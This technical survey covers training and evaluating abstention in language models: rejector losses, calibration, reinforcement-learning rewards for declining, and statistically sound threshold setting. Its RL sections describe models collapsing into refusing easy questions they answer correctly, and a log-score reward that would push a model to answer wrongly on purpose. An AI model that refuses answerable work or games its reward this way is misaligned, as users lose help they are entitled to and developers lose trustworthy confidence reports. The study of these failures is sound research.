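Plain cross-entropy gives the difference between a 10% and an 11% chance that an output is correct as much weight as the difference between 89% and 90%, although the system should withhold the output at either 10% or 11%. Cost-weighted cross-entropy and the surrogate loss both give the first difference about a ninth of the weight of the second, so outputs near the threshold have more influence on the rejector's training. Because both losses do this, it cannot explain an advantage of one over the other.

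The surrogate loss may also reduce overfitting. Cross-entropy on a correct example keeps falling as p approaches 1, so a large model can keep raising its confidence in labels it has memorised. The surrogate loss is lowest at moderate values, which in the rewriting experiment correspond to a "yes" probability of 0.56 for correct examples and 0.38 for wrong ones. This may be why the results varied so little between splits. One could test this with label smoothing, which trains cross-entropy towards targets such as 0.9 and 0.1 instead of 1 and 0.

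### A simpler loss and a newer experiment

A developer who wants a threshold at zero can get it without choosing α and β. Mao, Mohri and Zhong (2023), in *Predictor-Rejector Multi-Class Abstention*, propose a loss for fixed predictors that in the notation used here is

1[a = −1] · Φ(−r) + c · Φ(r)

where Φ can be the logistic function log(1 + exp(−t)) or the exponential function exp(−t). With the logistic version, the lowest average loss is at r = log(c/(1 − η)). This is zero at η = 1 − c whatever the value of c. At c = 0.05 it is +0.51 for η = 0.97 and −0.69 for η = 0.90. The exponential surrogate of the rewriting study needs its balancing condition because its first term also charges correct outputs a little for a high r.

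Mao and colleagues also prove a consistency bound for this loss, and report that it consistently outperformed existing methods on three image datasets. Those methods treat abstention as an extra class, so the comparison does not show how the loss performs against a cross-entropy rejector with a fitted threshold. *Theory and Algorithms for Learning with Multi-Class Abstention and Multi-Expert Deferral* (Mao, 2025) extends the approach to systems that pass each input to one of several experts. Abstention is the special case with one expert and a constant penalty for deferring.

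The nearest later experiment on language, *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, used plain cross-entropy and a more recent predictor, Qwen3-14B. The predictor gave four answers to each of 2,000 TriviaQA questions, and a second copy of the model learned from these 8,000 examples to judge whether an answer was correct, given only the question and the answer. Its score was the difference between the logits for "True" and "False", which avoids the problem with a single logit. The experiment then used 500 separate questions to convert the scores to probabilities.

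The experiment used rejection costs of 0.35 and 0.15 on 2,000 new questions. The baseline asked the original model whether its answer was correct and calibrated its response on the same 500 questions. Averaged over the two costs, the trained rejector raised coverage from 20.2% to 30.9% and lowered the error rate among released answers from 23.0% to 14.5%. Most of the extra coverage came at the stricter setting, where the baseline released two of the 2,000 answers and the trained rejector released 20.9% of them.

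As a further control, the researchers used the same 8,000 labels to recalibrate the original model's score without training a new rejector, and this brought no gain. The improvement came from the trained rejector learning to recognise errors that the original score missed. Its AUROC was 0.85, compared with 0.78 for the original score. Plain cross-entropy was enough to train it.

The training labels came from exact matching with reference answers, not from people. In a review of 150 responses, 40 of the 62 answers that matching had marked wrong were correct. The sample was not representative, so this doesn't give an overall error rate, but exact-match labels tend to make a rejector too strict. Correcting the scores of the reviewed answers barely changed the improvement on TriviaQA.

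The improvement carried over only partly to NQ-Open, another set of factual questions. The rejector again ranked answers better than the original score did (AUROC 0.79 versus 0.65). But 43% of the answers it released were wrong, and its average rejection loss was slightly higher than if it had withheld every answer.

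## Training the model's own confidence and its choice to abstain

A separate rejector requires running a second model on every output. Correctness labels can instead train the language model itself to state how likely its answer is to be correct, or to reply "I don't know". With a stated probability, the developer still decides which answers to release and can change the threshold at any time. Training the model to abstain builds that decision into the model, and is much less stable than training it to state a probability.

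### How yes-or-no labels train a probability

No label records that an output had a 70% chance of being correct. Training can still recover such figures if it uses a proper scoring rule, a score whose average is best when the stated confidence equals the true probability. The simplest is the Brier score. If the model states a confidence q, its loss is (1 − q)² when the output is correct and q² when it is wrong. For outputs that are correct with probability η, the average loss is

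η(1 − q)² + (1 − η)q² = (q − η)² + η(1 − η).

The last term does not depend on q, and (q − η)² is zero only at q = η, so the true probability is the best report.

Cross-entropy, also called the logarithmic score, has the same property. The slope of its average loss in q is (q − η) / (q(1 − q)), which is negative below η and positive above it.

Logarithmic loss penalizes confident mistakes much more than squared loss does. Raising the confidence from 0.9 to 0.999 on an output labelled wrong increases the squared loss from 0.81 to 0.998, but triples the logarithmic loss from 2.3 to 6.9. If the annotator mislabelled a correct output, logarithmic loss therefore distorts the model's confidence more.

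Abstention requires more than calibration, because a model that gives every output a confidence equal to its overall accuracy is calibrated, but its confidence doesn't separate correct outputs from incorrect ones. Studies of stated confidence therefore usually report AUROC, which measures how well confidence ranks correct answers above incorrect ones, alongside expected calibration error (ECE). ECE is calculated by grouping answers by stated confidence and averaging the gap between mean confidence and the share correct in each group, weighted by group size.

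### Fine-tuning a model to judge answers

*Large Language Models Must Be Taught to Know What They Don't Know* (Kapoor, Gruver and colleagues, 2024) compares three ways to learn, from graded answers, the probability that an answer is correct. Each gives a language model the question and the proposed answer. The first, a probe, leaves the model frozen and trains a small neural network on the features in its last layer. The second, low-rank adaptation (LoRA), also adjusts those features by training a small correction to the model's weights. The third uses LoRA but adds the question of whether the answer is correct to the prompt, and trains the model to choose between two tokens that stand for "no" and "yes".

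The adjusted weights serve only to judge answers. The original weights still generate them, so the predictor remains fixed and its labels stay valid.

Kapoor and colleagues trained six models of 7 or 13 billion parameters on about 20,000 graded answers from 16 collections of questions, then tested them on MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects. When the questions came with answer choices, the probe was enough to beat methods that use no labels. When the models had to write their own answers, good performance required adjusting the features, and LoRA with a prompt worked better than the probe.

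During fine-tuning, Kapoor and colleagues penalized the model for departing from the original model's word predictions. Averaged over the six models, the calibration error was 29.9% without the penalty and 10.8% with it. AUROC rose only from 70.2% to 71.6%, so the penalty mostly corrected the size of the probabilities rather than their order. This correction matters much more to a developer who takes a stated 95% at face value than to one who uses held-out labels to set the threshold for abstaining.

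They also varied the number of labels from 200 to 20,000. About 1,000 were enough to beat the simpler methods and did almost as well as 20,000. More labels kept helping, but by less after about 5,000. The number of labeled errors probably matters more than the total number of labels. If the predictor is wrong 40% of the time, 1,000 labels include 400 errors, but at the error rate of the rewriting study they include only 110.

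Kapoor and colleagues tested what the fine-tuned models had learned from the labels by replacing the answers in the training data with other, incorrect ones and keeping the original labels. An estimator trained on this data could learn only which questions the predictor tends to get wrong. It did about as well as the probe, but clearly worse than an estimator trained on the real answers. The fine-tuned models had therefore learned both to recognise hard questions and to judge answers.

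Neither skill depends on which model wrote the answers. Mistral 7B, fine-tuned in this way, ranked LLaMA-2 7B's answers better than LLaMA-2 7B ranked its own. *Generalized Correctness Models* later found, similarly, that one model can learn to judge many others. Using a second model as the judge is useful when the model being judged is available only through a paid interface that hides its internal activations. For this case, *Uncertainty Estimation and Quantification for LLMs* (Liu, Pan and colleagues, 2024) proposes passing the question and the closed model's answer through an open model and training the estimator on the open model's activations.

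The estimators also generalized to some material that differed from their training questions. Almost none of the training questions were about the social sciences, but the estimates were about as good there as in other subjects. Training on free-form answers carried over to multiple-choice questions more easily than the reverse.

People gave few of these labels. GPT-3.5 Turbo graded the free-form answers, given the question and the reference answer. To check its grades, some of the researchers graded answers in five subjects by hand. The accuracy GPT-3.5 Turbo measured differed from theirs by 8.7 percentage points on average, compared with 16.8 for string matching and 4.5 for GPT-4. In anatomy and mathematics, the gap for GPT-3.5 Turbo was 14.8 points. A gap of zero would not prove that the labels were right, because a grader that passes ten wrong answers and fails ten right ones still measures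 the correct accuracy.

A model's own consistency can replace most of the labels. Steyvers, Belem and Smyth (2025), in *Generalization of Fine-Tuned Uncertainty Communication and Metacognition in Large Language Models*, sampled several answers to each question and computed the share that agreed with the most common one. They used correctness only to convert each level of agreement into an accuracy, then trained the model to state that accuracy as its confidence. This takes far fewer labels than learning from the text of each answer, because the labels are needed only to fit a single curve from agreement to accuracy. However, an error the model repeats every time gets the same high target as an equally consistent correct answer.

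On new questions from the training subjects, GPT-4.1-mini's calibration error fell by 0.57 and its AUROC rose by 0.17, with no clear change in accuracy. The improvement partly carried over to medicine and law. But a model trained to state its confidence as a number did not reliably get better at choosing which of two questions it was more likely to answer correctly. The model improved broadly only when it was trained on both tasks.

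### Turning the estimate into wording

A system can release a doubtful answer with a warning instead of withholding it. Mielke and colleagues did this with BlenderBot, the chatbot that answered about 5% of trivia questions correctly. They trained a calibrator to estimate the probability that an answer was correct from the chatbot's internal activations, using 50,000 answers that a program had labelled by string matching. They also fine-tuned the chatbot to rewrite its answers in confident or doubtful wording. The system used confident wording when the calibrator's estimate was above 0.375 and doubtful wording otherwise.

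The share of correct answers among those that people judged to sound confident rose from 13.7% to 38.9%. The number of confident answers fell from 1,062 to 72 out of 3,793, so the number that were both confident and correct also fell, from about 145 to 28. Overall accuracy stayed close to 5%. Caution alone doesn't explain the improvement, because when the system asked for doubtful wording every time, only 22.2% of the few answers that still sounded confident were correct.

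The calibrator may have learned mostly which questions are hard. A version given only the chatbot's encoding of the question was nearly as accurate as the full version, with a logarithmic loss of 0.180 compared with 0.165. A separate model given the question and answer as text reached 0.164, so access to the chatbot's activations brought no clear advantage.

Human labels played a supporting role in training. The researchers used one set of 2,000 labelled answers to train a classifier to recognise confident and doubtful wording, and to decide when to stop training the calibrator. They used a second set of 2,000 to tune the settings. They chose the 0.375 threshold on 1,000 human-labelled test questions, which they left out of the final results. Most of the human labelling was for the test, in which three annotators judged each of 20,000 answers, covering the original chatbot and three wording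 settings.

### Rewarding the answer and the confidence together

The methods so far don't change the model's answers. Reinforcement learning can train answers and confidence together. The model generates several responses to a question, a grader gives each one a reward, and training makes the responses with above-average rewards more likely. A reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise doesn't penalize guessing or false claims of certainty.

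Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, had the model state a confidence q after each answer and subtracted the Brier loss from the correctness reward. A correct answer then earns 1 − (1 − q)², and a wrong one earns −q². One might worry that the model would give answers that are certain to be wrong, since it could then predict its failure perfectly. A short calculation rules this out. If the answer has a chance η of being correct, the best report is q = η, and the average reward is

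η − η(1 − η) = η².

This increases with η, so the model earns the most by giving its best answer and stating the true probability.

The logarithmic score does not work here, because its loss has no upper limit. If the model's answer has a 50% chance of being correct and the model honestly reports that confidence, it earns 0.50 − 0.69 = −0.19 on average. It would earn 0 by giving a deliberately wrong answer with a stated confidence of zero. The model therefore earns more by answering wrongly on purpose whenever its best answer has less than about a 65% chance of being correct.

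In the main experiment, Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 questions that require facts from several paragraphs, and removed some of the needed paragraphs. Training on correctness alone gave 63.0% accuracy, a calibration error of 0.37 and an AUROC of 0.50, about what a model would score by claiming certainty every time. Adding the Brier term gave 62.1% accuracy, a calibration error of 0.03 and an AUROC of 0.69. On mathematics problems, it lowered the calibration error from 0.26 to 0.10. All the labels came from automatic checks, which used exact matching for the first dataset and a program that compares mathematical expressions for the second.

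A separate classifier, trained on whether the ordinary model's answers were correct, did nearly as well on familiar questions, with a calibration error of 0.07 and an AUROC of 0.66. The average probability of the words in the answer ranked answers even better, with an AUROC of 0.72, but it was far too high as an estimate of the chance that the answer was correct. The combined training had a clearer advantage on six other datasets, with an AUROC of 0.68 compared with 0.58 for the classifier and 0.60 for the average word probability.

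### Abstention as an action

Instead of stating a number, the model can learn to decline. A common reward is +1 for a right answer, −λ for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining. Answering then earns η − λ(1 − η) on average, which is above zero when

η > λ / (1 + λ).

This is another form of the rule for releasing an output. Setting λ/(1 + λ) equal to 1 − c gives λ = (1 − c)/c, so a rejection cost of c = 0.05 corresponds to λ = 19. The two scales are equivalent, because subtracting the rejection loss from c and dividing by c gives 1 for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and −19 for a wrong answer.

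The training differs because the model's answers change as it learns, so each new batch of responses needs new grades. In *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, a single run on 504 questions required grades for 12,096 responses. This is why automatic checks supply nearly all the labels in this research.

### Collapse into never or always abstaining

If the model starts out answering every question, all the responses it samples for a question are answers, and training compares their rewards only with each other. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* points out that the penalty for wrong answers then gives the model no reason to abstain. A higher λ widens the reward gap between right and wrong answers, but the samples include no abstentions for training to reinforce. Training can therefore improve the answers while coverage stays near 100%, whatever the penalty.

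A model can collapse into always abstaining when the penalty λ for a wrong answer is large. Suppose λ = 19 and the model answers every question. Half the questions are easy, with a 98% chance of success, and half are hard, with a 60% chance. An answer earns an average of 0.98 − 19 × 0.02 = 0.60 on an easy question and 0.60 − 19 × 0.40 = −7.0 on a hard one, or −3.2 overall. Answering only the easy questions would earn 0.30 per question, and never answering would earn 0. Abstaining on a hard question raises the expected reward almost twelve times as much as answering an easy one, so a model that doesn't yet distinguish them well will stop answering both.

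Once a model almost always abstains, it has trouble recovering, because it rarely gives an answer that could be rewarded as correct. If the model answers with probability p, the reward changes its tendency to answer at a rate proportional to p(1 − p). This factor is 0.25 when the model answers half the time and 0.001 when it answers once in a thousand times.

The usual safeguard is a penalty based on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which grows as the model departs from its original behaviour. Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026) prove in *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient and the KL Anchor* that the penalty's pull back towards answering contains the same factor p(1 − p) as the reward signal, so the two fade together.

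Their proof identifies three conditions for the collapse: answering everything must lose reward on average, the questions must share a limited set of parameters, and abstention must be a discrete choice. The first condition holds whenever the model's accuracy is below λ/(1 + λ), which is normal for a system that needs to abstain. For instance, the sentence-rewriting predictor was right 89% of the time, so at λ = 19 it would lose an average of 1.2 in reward per answer.

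Che and colleagues produced the collapse in Qwen2.5-1.5B by training it on a mixture of easy and hard trivia questions chosen to meet the first condition. They tested the model on 500 easy questions that were not in the training data. Within ten training steps, its median probability of answering them fell from 1.000 to 0.008 or less in all three runs. When the researchers forced the model to answer, it was still right 94% to 97% of the time. In a control experiment, they removed the reward signal from the hard questions only, and the median stayed at 1.000, which showed that the signal from the hard questions had caused the model to stop answering the easy ones.

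A larger model, with 7 billion parameters, also stopped answering within ten steps. It kept refusing for about 6,000 steps and then started answering again, although this was a single run. In both experiments, the model's first word determined whether it answered or refused, so refusals in free text might behave differently.

On the reward curve, this failure looks like steady progress. In the example with λ = 19, the average reward would rise from −3.2 to 0 as the model stopped answering. Measuring coverage on questions that the original model answered reliably would reveal the failure, and so would forcing the model to answer some of the questions it declines.

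Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a popular training method, can also change the intended threshold because it divides the rewards for each question by their standard deviation. Suppose 15 of 16 responses abstain and one answers. The answer's scaled reward is +3.9 if it is right and −3.9 if it is wrong, whether λ is 1 or 19. Once answers are this rare, the model learns to answer when it is more than 50% likely to be right, even if the developer set λ to 19 to require 95%.

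### Two repairs

Che and colleagues recommend removing abstention from training. The model answers every question and reports a confidence, and the developer applies the threshold afterwards. Their reward is close to the one Damani and colleagues used, but it gives correctness more weight than the Brier term. With equal weights, the average reward is η², whose slope is only 0.1 at η = 0.05, so the model gains little from improving on the hardest questions. Doubling the weight on correctness adds 1 to the slope at every η.

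With this repair, the 1.5-billion-parameter model's coverage rose from 47% to about 80%, and its accuracy from 43% to 69%. A program graded the answers, and a linear model read the confidence from the language model's activations. No one has tested whether the same training works when the model states its confidence in words.

*Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully* (Arora, Liu and colleagues, 2026) keeps abstention as an action but changes what training maximises. It first shows that ordinary rewards for abstaining work only within a narrow range. In a maze task, an agent could try to reach a goal or retreat to a safe square nearby. Reaching the goal earned 1 and failing earned 0. With one standard method, the agent learned never to retreat when retreating earned 0.1, and always to retreat at every tested reward of 0.3 or more.

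Their alternative uses logarithms of probabilities. In terms of the rejection cost c, the training objective for each question is

c · log P(right answer) + (1 − c) · log(1 − P(wrong answer)).

As right answers become rare, the first logarithm becomes steeper, which offsets the fading signal and keeps the model trying.

The drawback is a less strict policy. Suppose the model has a fixed chance η of being right whenever it answers a given question. If η is at least 1 − c, the objective is highest when the model always answers, as before. If η is lower, the best policy is to answer with probability c/(1 − η), which makes the chance of giving a wrong answer exactly c. With c = 0.05, the model would answer half the time at η = 0.90 and a tenth of the time at η = 0.50, although abstaining minimizes the rejection loss in both cases.

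An automatic checker supplied the labels for problems from AIME, a mathematics competition. The most cautious setting cut wrong answers from 79.1% of problems to 8.9%, while right answers fell by only 3.1 percentage points. This is a large improvement over always guessing. But that setting corresponds to c = 0.2, at which the model should release an answer only if it is more than 80% likely to be right. The model answered at most 17.8% of the problems correctly, so at most two thirds of its released answers were right. Under the intended reward, it scored at most 0.76 per problem, while abstaining on everything would have scored 0.80.

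Arora and colleagues also compared their method with training on Damani and colleagues' reward and then applying a threshold. On mathematics problems, their method gave more right answers and fewer wrong ones. This may be partly because the equal weighting in Damani and colleagues' reward gives little incentive to improve on hard problems. A comparison using the heavier weight on correctness would test this.

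Learned abstention has a clearer advantage on tasks with many steps, because a rejector that judges only the finished output may act too late to prevent damage. In Minesweeper, for example, uncovering a mine ends the game. Arora and colleagues rewarded a 4-billion-parameter model for avoiding mines even if it did not finish the board. Its success rate was 77.4% with this reward and 67.4% without it, and the share of games in which it hit a mine was 6.0% with the reward and 17.0% without it. An ordinary policy-gradient method with the same rewards collapsed and never finished a board.

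### Whether the model learns to abstain or to answer

A model that makes fewer errors after abstention training may have learned to withhold fewer right answers, or it may know more. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) separated these effects in *Strong Yet Controllable LLM Abstention Without Learning to Abstain*. They tested TruthRL, a reinforcement-learning method that usually gives +1 for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and −1 for a wrong one, on three models and three sets of factual questions. For comparison, they withheld the lowest-confidence answers from the same models before this training, until coverage matched that of the trained models.

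TruthRL had the lower error rate, but it was no better at choosing which questions to abstain on. Of the questions it abstained on, the original model had answered 84.3% wrongly. The figure was 84.6% when the confidence score was semantic entropy, which measures how much repeated answers to a question differ in meaning. TruthRL's remaining advantage came from answering more questions correctly.

Zhang and colleagues therefore trained the models for accuracy alone, then fitted a probe to predict correctness. At equal coverage, their error rate was 1.5 percentage points lower than TruthRL's on average, and lower in 17 of 27 comparisons. Most of that advantage came from one of the three models, Qwen3-8B. TruthRL did slightly better on the other two, so the results are closer to a tie than a win for either approach.

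The larger difference was in how much control the developer has over coverage. Changing TruthRL's reward for abstaining from −0.5 to +0.5 should raise the chance of being right that the model needs before it answers from 25% to 75%. But for Qwen2.5-7B on TriviaQA, coverage only moved from 73.9% to 72.7%. With a probe, the developer can reach any coverage by moving the threshold. The probe does need new correctness labels after the accuracy training, because that training often weakened the model's own confidence signals. Language models supplied all the labels, one during training and another during testing.

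*Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* reached a similar conclusion with Qwen3-14B. Its trained rejector released 30.9% of answers, of which 14.5% were wrong. It also tested four versions of reinforcement learning that trained the model to answer or abstain. The best version released 27.6% of answers, of which 22.1% were wrong. Raising the requested probability of correctness from 65% to 85% lowered that version's coverage by only 2 percentage points, while the rejector's coverage fell from about 41% to 21%. The twelve reinforcement-learning runs took 23.7 hours, and the three rejector runs took 1.9 hours. The training budget was small, and results varied too much between runs to establish whether any change to the reinforcement learning helped.

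For a system that gives a single answer, the evidence favours training the predictor for accuracy and deciding separately when to abstain. This also works better with human labels, because people can judge a fixed set of answers once instead of grading every response during training.

### Learning from human ratings

In *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes*, Menick, Trebacz and colleagues (2022) trained GopherCite, a 280-billion-parameter model that answers a question and quotes a web page as evidence. Paid raters judged whether each answer was plausible and whether the quotation supported it, and chose the better of two answers. The researchers trained a reward model to predict these judgements and used it to grade new answers during reinforcement learning, so people did not have to grade every response.

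GopherCite used the same reward model to decide when to abstain. It generated many answers to a question, kept the one with the highest score, and declined to answer if that score was too low. On a selection of factual search questions, raters found 80% of its answers both plausible and supported. When it declined the third of questions with the lowest scores, the share rose to 90% of the remaining answers. On questions that needed longer explanations, the share rose from 67% to 80%.

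A perfect rejector could have answered 89% of the factual questions, with 90% of those answers being good. GopherCite answered about 67%, and around 60% of the answers it withheld were good. Part of the difficulty may be that the same reward model score both selects the answer and decides whether to withhold it. Picking the highest-scoring of many answers favours those that the reward model overrates, and a threshold on the same score cannot filter them out.

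The labels also measured whether the quotation convincingly supported the answer, not whether the answer was true, although raters had to reject answers they knew to be false. Menick and colleagues found that the model could select misleading evidence even from authoritative sources. A rejector trained on such labels will let a false statement through if a web page supports it.

### Acceptance as a substitute for correctness

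Products with many users can collect labels without paying raters. Cursor, a program for writing code, predicts a programmer's next edit, and the programmer presses the Tab key to accept it. In *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain describe training the prediction model on these responses. Their simplified example gives a reward of 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one and 0 for showing nothing. If the chance of acceptance is p, a suggestion earns

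0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

on average, so the model should make it when p is above 25%. This corresponds to λ = 1/3, or a rejection cost of 0.75. The reward in actual use also takes the length of the suggestion into account.

The new model made 21% fewer suggestions, and programmers accepted them at a 28% higher rate. Multiplying 0.79 by 1.28 gives 1.01, so for the same number of requests, programmers accepted about as many suggestions as before and had fewer unwanted ones to dismiss. If the aim is to avoid distracting people, acceptance is close to the right thing to measure.

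Whether a programmer accepts a suggestion is a poor measure of whether the code is correct. RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment*, an open reproduction of Cursor's method, counts a suggestion as rejected if the programmer does not press Tab within ten seconds or makes another edit first. A correct suggestion therefore counts as wrong if the programmer reads slowly or prefers to type, while a faulty one counts as right if it looks plausible enough to accept, even if the programmer deletes it a minute later. As in the experiments of Wen and colleagues, errors that look convincing are the most likely to pass.

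Programmers who ignore correct suggestions have the same effect as annotators who mark correct outputs as wrong, so the harm is greatest at high thresholds. If programmers ignore 30% of correct suggestions and never accept a wrong one, a model with a threshold of 25% would still make any suggestion that had more than a 36% chance of being correct, but a model with a threshold of 95% would never suggest anything.

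Withheld suggestions also produce no labels. If the model wrongly learns that programmers dislike a certain kind of suggestion, it stops making suggestions of that kind and so gets no labels that could correct the mistake. A developer can avoid this by showing a small random share of the suggestions the model would have withheld. The developer can also measure correctness directly by running tests on a sample of the accepted code.

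## Setting the threshold and testing the result

A separate rejector and a model that states its own confidence both give each output a score. The developer still has to choose the minimum score for releasing an output, then measure how often the released outputs are wrong.

A threshold that comes with the training method needs the same checks. In the rewriting study, the surrogate loss's threshold of zero was too lenient when the rejection cost was small. A default can also be far too strict. Zhang (2026), in *Multimodal Abstention That Preserves Acquired Correct Answers*, added a classifier to a model that answers multiple-choice questions about images, so that the system could abstain on unanswerable ones. At the classifier's default threshold, the system withheld 298 correct answers on 5,626 answerable questions. Zhang then used separate labels to choose a threshold that would withhold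 correct answers on at most 0.5% of answerable questions. With this threshold, the system withheld only 8 correct answers, but it abstained on 74% of the unanswerable questions instead of 92%.

### Three sets of labels

A developer should divide the labelled outputs into three sets: one for training the rejector, one for setting the threshold and one for the final test. A rejector usually separates right from wrong better on its training examples than on new ones, so a threshold based on those examples would be too lenient. Results on the second set are biased in a similar way, because the developer picks a threshold that does well on it. The test set gives a fair estimate only if the developer uses it once, after everything else is final.

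*Certified by Abstention* (Balaji, 2026) trained scores on 30% of a set of mathematics problems, set thresholds on another 40% and tested them on the remaining 30%. The rewriting study had no separate test set. It measured every value of c on its validation labels, so a developer who picked the value that gave 95% precision on those labels would need new labels to confirm that precision.

Outputs that share a source belong in the same set, or the test will include some material the model saw in training. Balaji kept all solutions to one problem together, and Zhang did the same with questions about related images. Rewritten sentences are most naturally grouped by the encyclopaedia article they came from.

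### Choosing a point on the precision–coverage curve

To set the threshold, the developer sorts the outputs in the second set from the highest score to the lowest. Each cut in this list has a coverage and a precision, and plotting these pairs gives the precision–coverage curve. The table shows six cuts for a hypothetical set of 500 outputs, 55 of them wrong.

| Outputs released | Wrong outputs released | Coverage | Precision |
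|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | 3 | 50% | 98.8% |
| 350 | 9 | 70% | 97.4% |
| 400 | 14 | 80% | 96.5% |
| 450 | 22 | 90% | 95.1% |
| 470 | 30 | 94% | 93.6% |
| 500 | 55 | 100% | 89.0% |

For a precision target of 95%, the best of these cuts is at 450 outputs, and the threshold is the score of the 450th output. A developer who has set a rejection cost c should instead minimise the number of wrong outputs released plus c times the number withheld. At c = 0.05, this total is 24.5 for the cut at 450 and 15.5 for the cut at 250, so the stricter cut is much better. Of the 50 outputs between the cuts at 400 and 450, 8 are wrong (16%), but the error rate across all 450 stays below 5% because so many of the higher-scoring outputs are correct.

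*Confidence Estimation in Automatic Short Answer Grading with LLMs* (Cong, Hahn et al., 2026) measured such a curve against human labels. A language model marked pupils' short science answers as correct or incorrect, and 70.4% of its marks agreed with the human ones. After the researchers withheld the 40% of marks with the lowest confidence, about 90% of the rest agreed. A perfect confidence ranking would have raised agreement to 100%, because only 29.6% of all the marks disagreed with the human ones.

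### Good calibration and good ranking

The next table compares a score that is only well calibrated to one that only ranks well. Half the outputs are easy, with a 95% chance of being correct, and half are hard, with a 65% chance.

| | Score on easy outputs | Score on hard outputs | Calibration error | AUROC | Best precision at 50% coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score A | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0 | 0.50 | 80% |
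| Score B | 0.999 | 0.99 | 0.19 | 0.73 | 95% |

Score A is useless for abstention even though it is perfectly calibrated. Score B is badly overconfident, but a threshold between 0.99 and 0.999 separates the easy half from the hard half.

Recalibrating a score therefore often doesn't improve abstention when the developer sets the threshold from labels. Rabanser and Papernot (2025) point out in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* that an adjustment that preserves the order of the scores doesn't change which outputs are released at each level of coverage. In their image experiments, temperature scaling, which divides the model's raw scores by a constant, greatly improved calibration but hardly narrowed the gap to a perfect ranking. Averaging five independently trained networks narrowed the gap most, because averaging changes the order. They advise against histogram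 binning, which replaces all the scores in a range with one value and so loses their order.

*How Reliable are Confidence Estimators for Large Reasoning Models?* (Khanmohammadi, Miahi and colleagues, 2026) compared more than ten ways of estimating confidence on 347,496 outputs from six models. The best AUROC, 0.672, and the best calibration error, 0.148, came from different methods, and the paper concludes that there is a persistent trade-off between the two. Its figures give little support for this, since the best-calibrated method had an AUROC of 0.670, and AUROC varied between models by far more than that 0.002 difference. The low AUROCs are more worrying, because even the method with the highest one ranked a wrong answer above a right one about a third of the time.

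AUROC can mislead because it averages over all thresholds, while a system uses only one. If there are 900 correct outputs and 100 wrong ones, with half of the wrong ones scored above every correct output and the other half below all of them, the AUROC is 0.50, no better than guessing. Yet withholding the 50 lowest-scored outputs raises precision from 90% to 94.7%, a gain that is visible on the curve but not from the AUROC alone.

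### How uncertain a measured error rate is

Suppose the developer picks the cut at 450 and tests its threshold on 500 new outputs. The system releases 450 of them, and 23 of those are wrong, an error rate of 5.1%. The exact (Clopper-Pearson) 95% confidence interval for the true error rate runs from 3.3% to 7.6%, so the rejector's true error rate could be well below a 5% target or well above it.

The interval comes from the binomial distribution. *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees* proves that, for a threshold fixed in advance, the number of errors follows this distribution given the number of outputs released. The sample size is therefore the 450 released outputs, not the 500 labelled ones.

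The true error rate can be above zero even if a test finds no errors. If the rate is p, the chance of seeing no errors among 300 released outputs is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. That chance is about 5% when p is 1%, so 1% is the 95% upper bound on p. For n outputs without an error, the bound is close to 3/n.

A test on 450 released outputs shows with 95% confidence that the error rate is below 5% only if at most 14 of them (3.1%) are wrong. A rejector with a true error rate of 4% needs about 2,700 released outputs for an 80% chance of passing such a test, but at 3% it needs only about 630. Making the threshold slightly stricter can therefore remove the need for most of the test labels.

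These calculations assume that the outputs are independent. *Risk-Controlled Selective LLM Answering by Pricing Label-Free Checks* (2026) had an average of 4.74 answers per problem, and errors on the same problem had a correlation of 0.45. Under the standard formula for clustered samples, each such answer counts as 1/(1 + 3.74 × 0.45), or 0.37, of an independent one. If the 450 released outputs were clustered like this, they would count as about 170 independent ones, and the interval would widen to roughly 2% to 10%.

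The same caution applies to Zhang's last check, in which the finished system ran once on 912 new answerable questions and lost no correct answers. The questions came in 228 groups of related questions, so the safer conclusion is that at most 1.3% of such groups would contain a loss. If the questions were independent, the upper bound on the loss rate per question would be 0.3%.

### Choosing among many thresholds

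A developer who tries many thresholds on the same labels is more likely to find one that passes by luck. If the target is an error rate of 5% or less, but the score is useless and the true error rate is 6% at every threshold, the 50 highest-scoring outputs will still meet the target 42% of the time, and the top 200 will meet it 34% of the time. A developer who checks both will find at least one that passes 54% of the time. If the developer can try every threshold, the chance is at least 94%, because the single highest-scoring output is correct 94% of the time.

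The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the permitted chance of a false pass among the thresholds. If the developer allows 5% overall and tries 20 thresholds, the test for each one can have only a 0.25% chance of a false pass. The next table applies this to the earlier example.

| Outputs released | Wrong outputs released | Most errors allowed, one threshold fixed in advance | Most errors allowed, 20 thresholds |
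|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | 3 | 6 | 3 |
| 350 | 9 | 10 | 6 |
| 400 | 14 | 12 | 8 |
| 450 | 22 | 14 | 10 |

With the correction, only the cut at 250 passes the test. The developer gets a guarantee of 95% precision, but coverage is 50% instead of the 90% that the uncorrected curve seemed to allow.

Testing the thresholds in a fixed order preserves more coverage. The developer starts with a strict threshold, tests each one at the full 5% level, and stops at the first failure. The procedure can select a threshold that misses the target only if the first such threshold in the order passes its test, which has at most a 5% chance of happening. With the four thresholds in the table, the cuts at 250 and 350 pass and the cut at 400 fails, so coverage is 70%. The developer must choose the thresholds and their order without looking at the labels used for the tests, for instance by using the scores of training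 outputs.

The order also has to start at a threshold that releases enough outputs to pass. Even if none of its m released outputs contains an error, a threshold passes only if (1 − α)ᵐ is at most δ, where α is the target error rate and δ the permitted chance of a false pass. With both at 5%, m must be at least 59, or 117 if δ is shared among 20 thresholds. For a δ of 10% shared among ten thresholds, *Decoupling Solving from Abstention* (2026) gives minimums of 44 at a 10% target error rate and 13 at a 30% target.

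A test order that starts below the minimum stops immediately. Balaji therefore starts at or above the minimum, usually at two to four times it, so that the first test can pass despite an error or two. On seven language models, with the target error rate set to three quarters of each model's own, average coverage was 16%, compared with 5% under the Bonferroni correction. *I-CALM* (2026) uses several starting points and divides δ among those instead of among all the thresholds.

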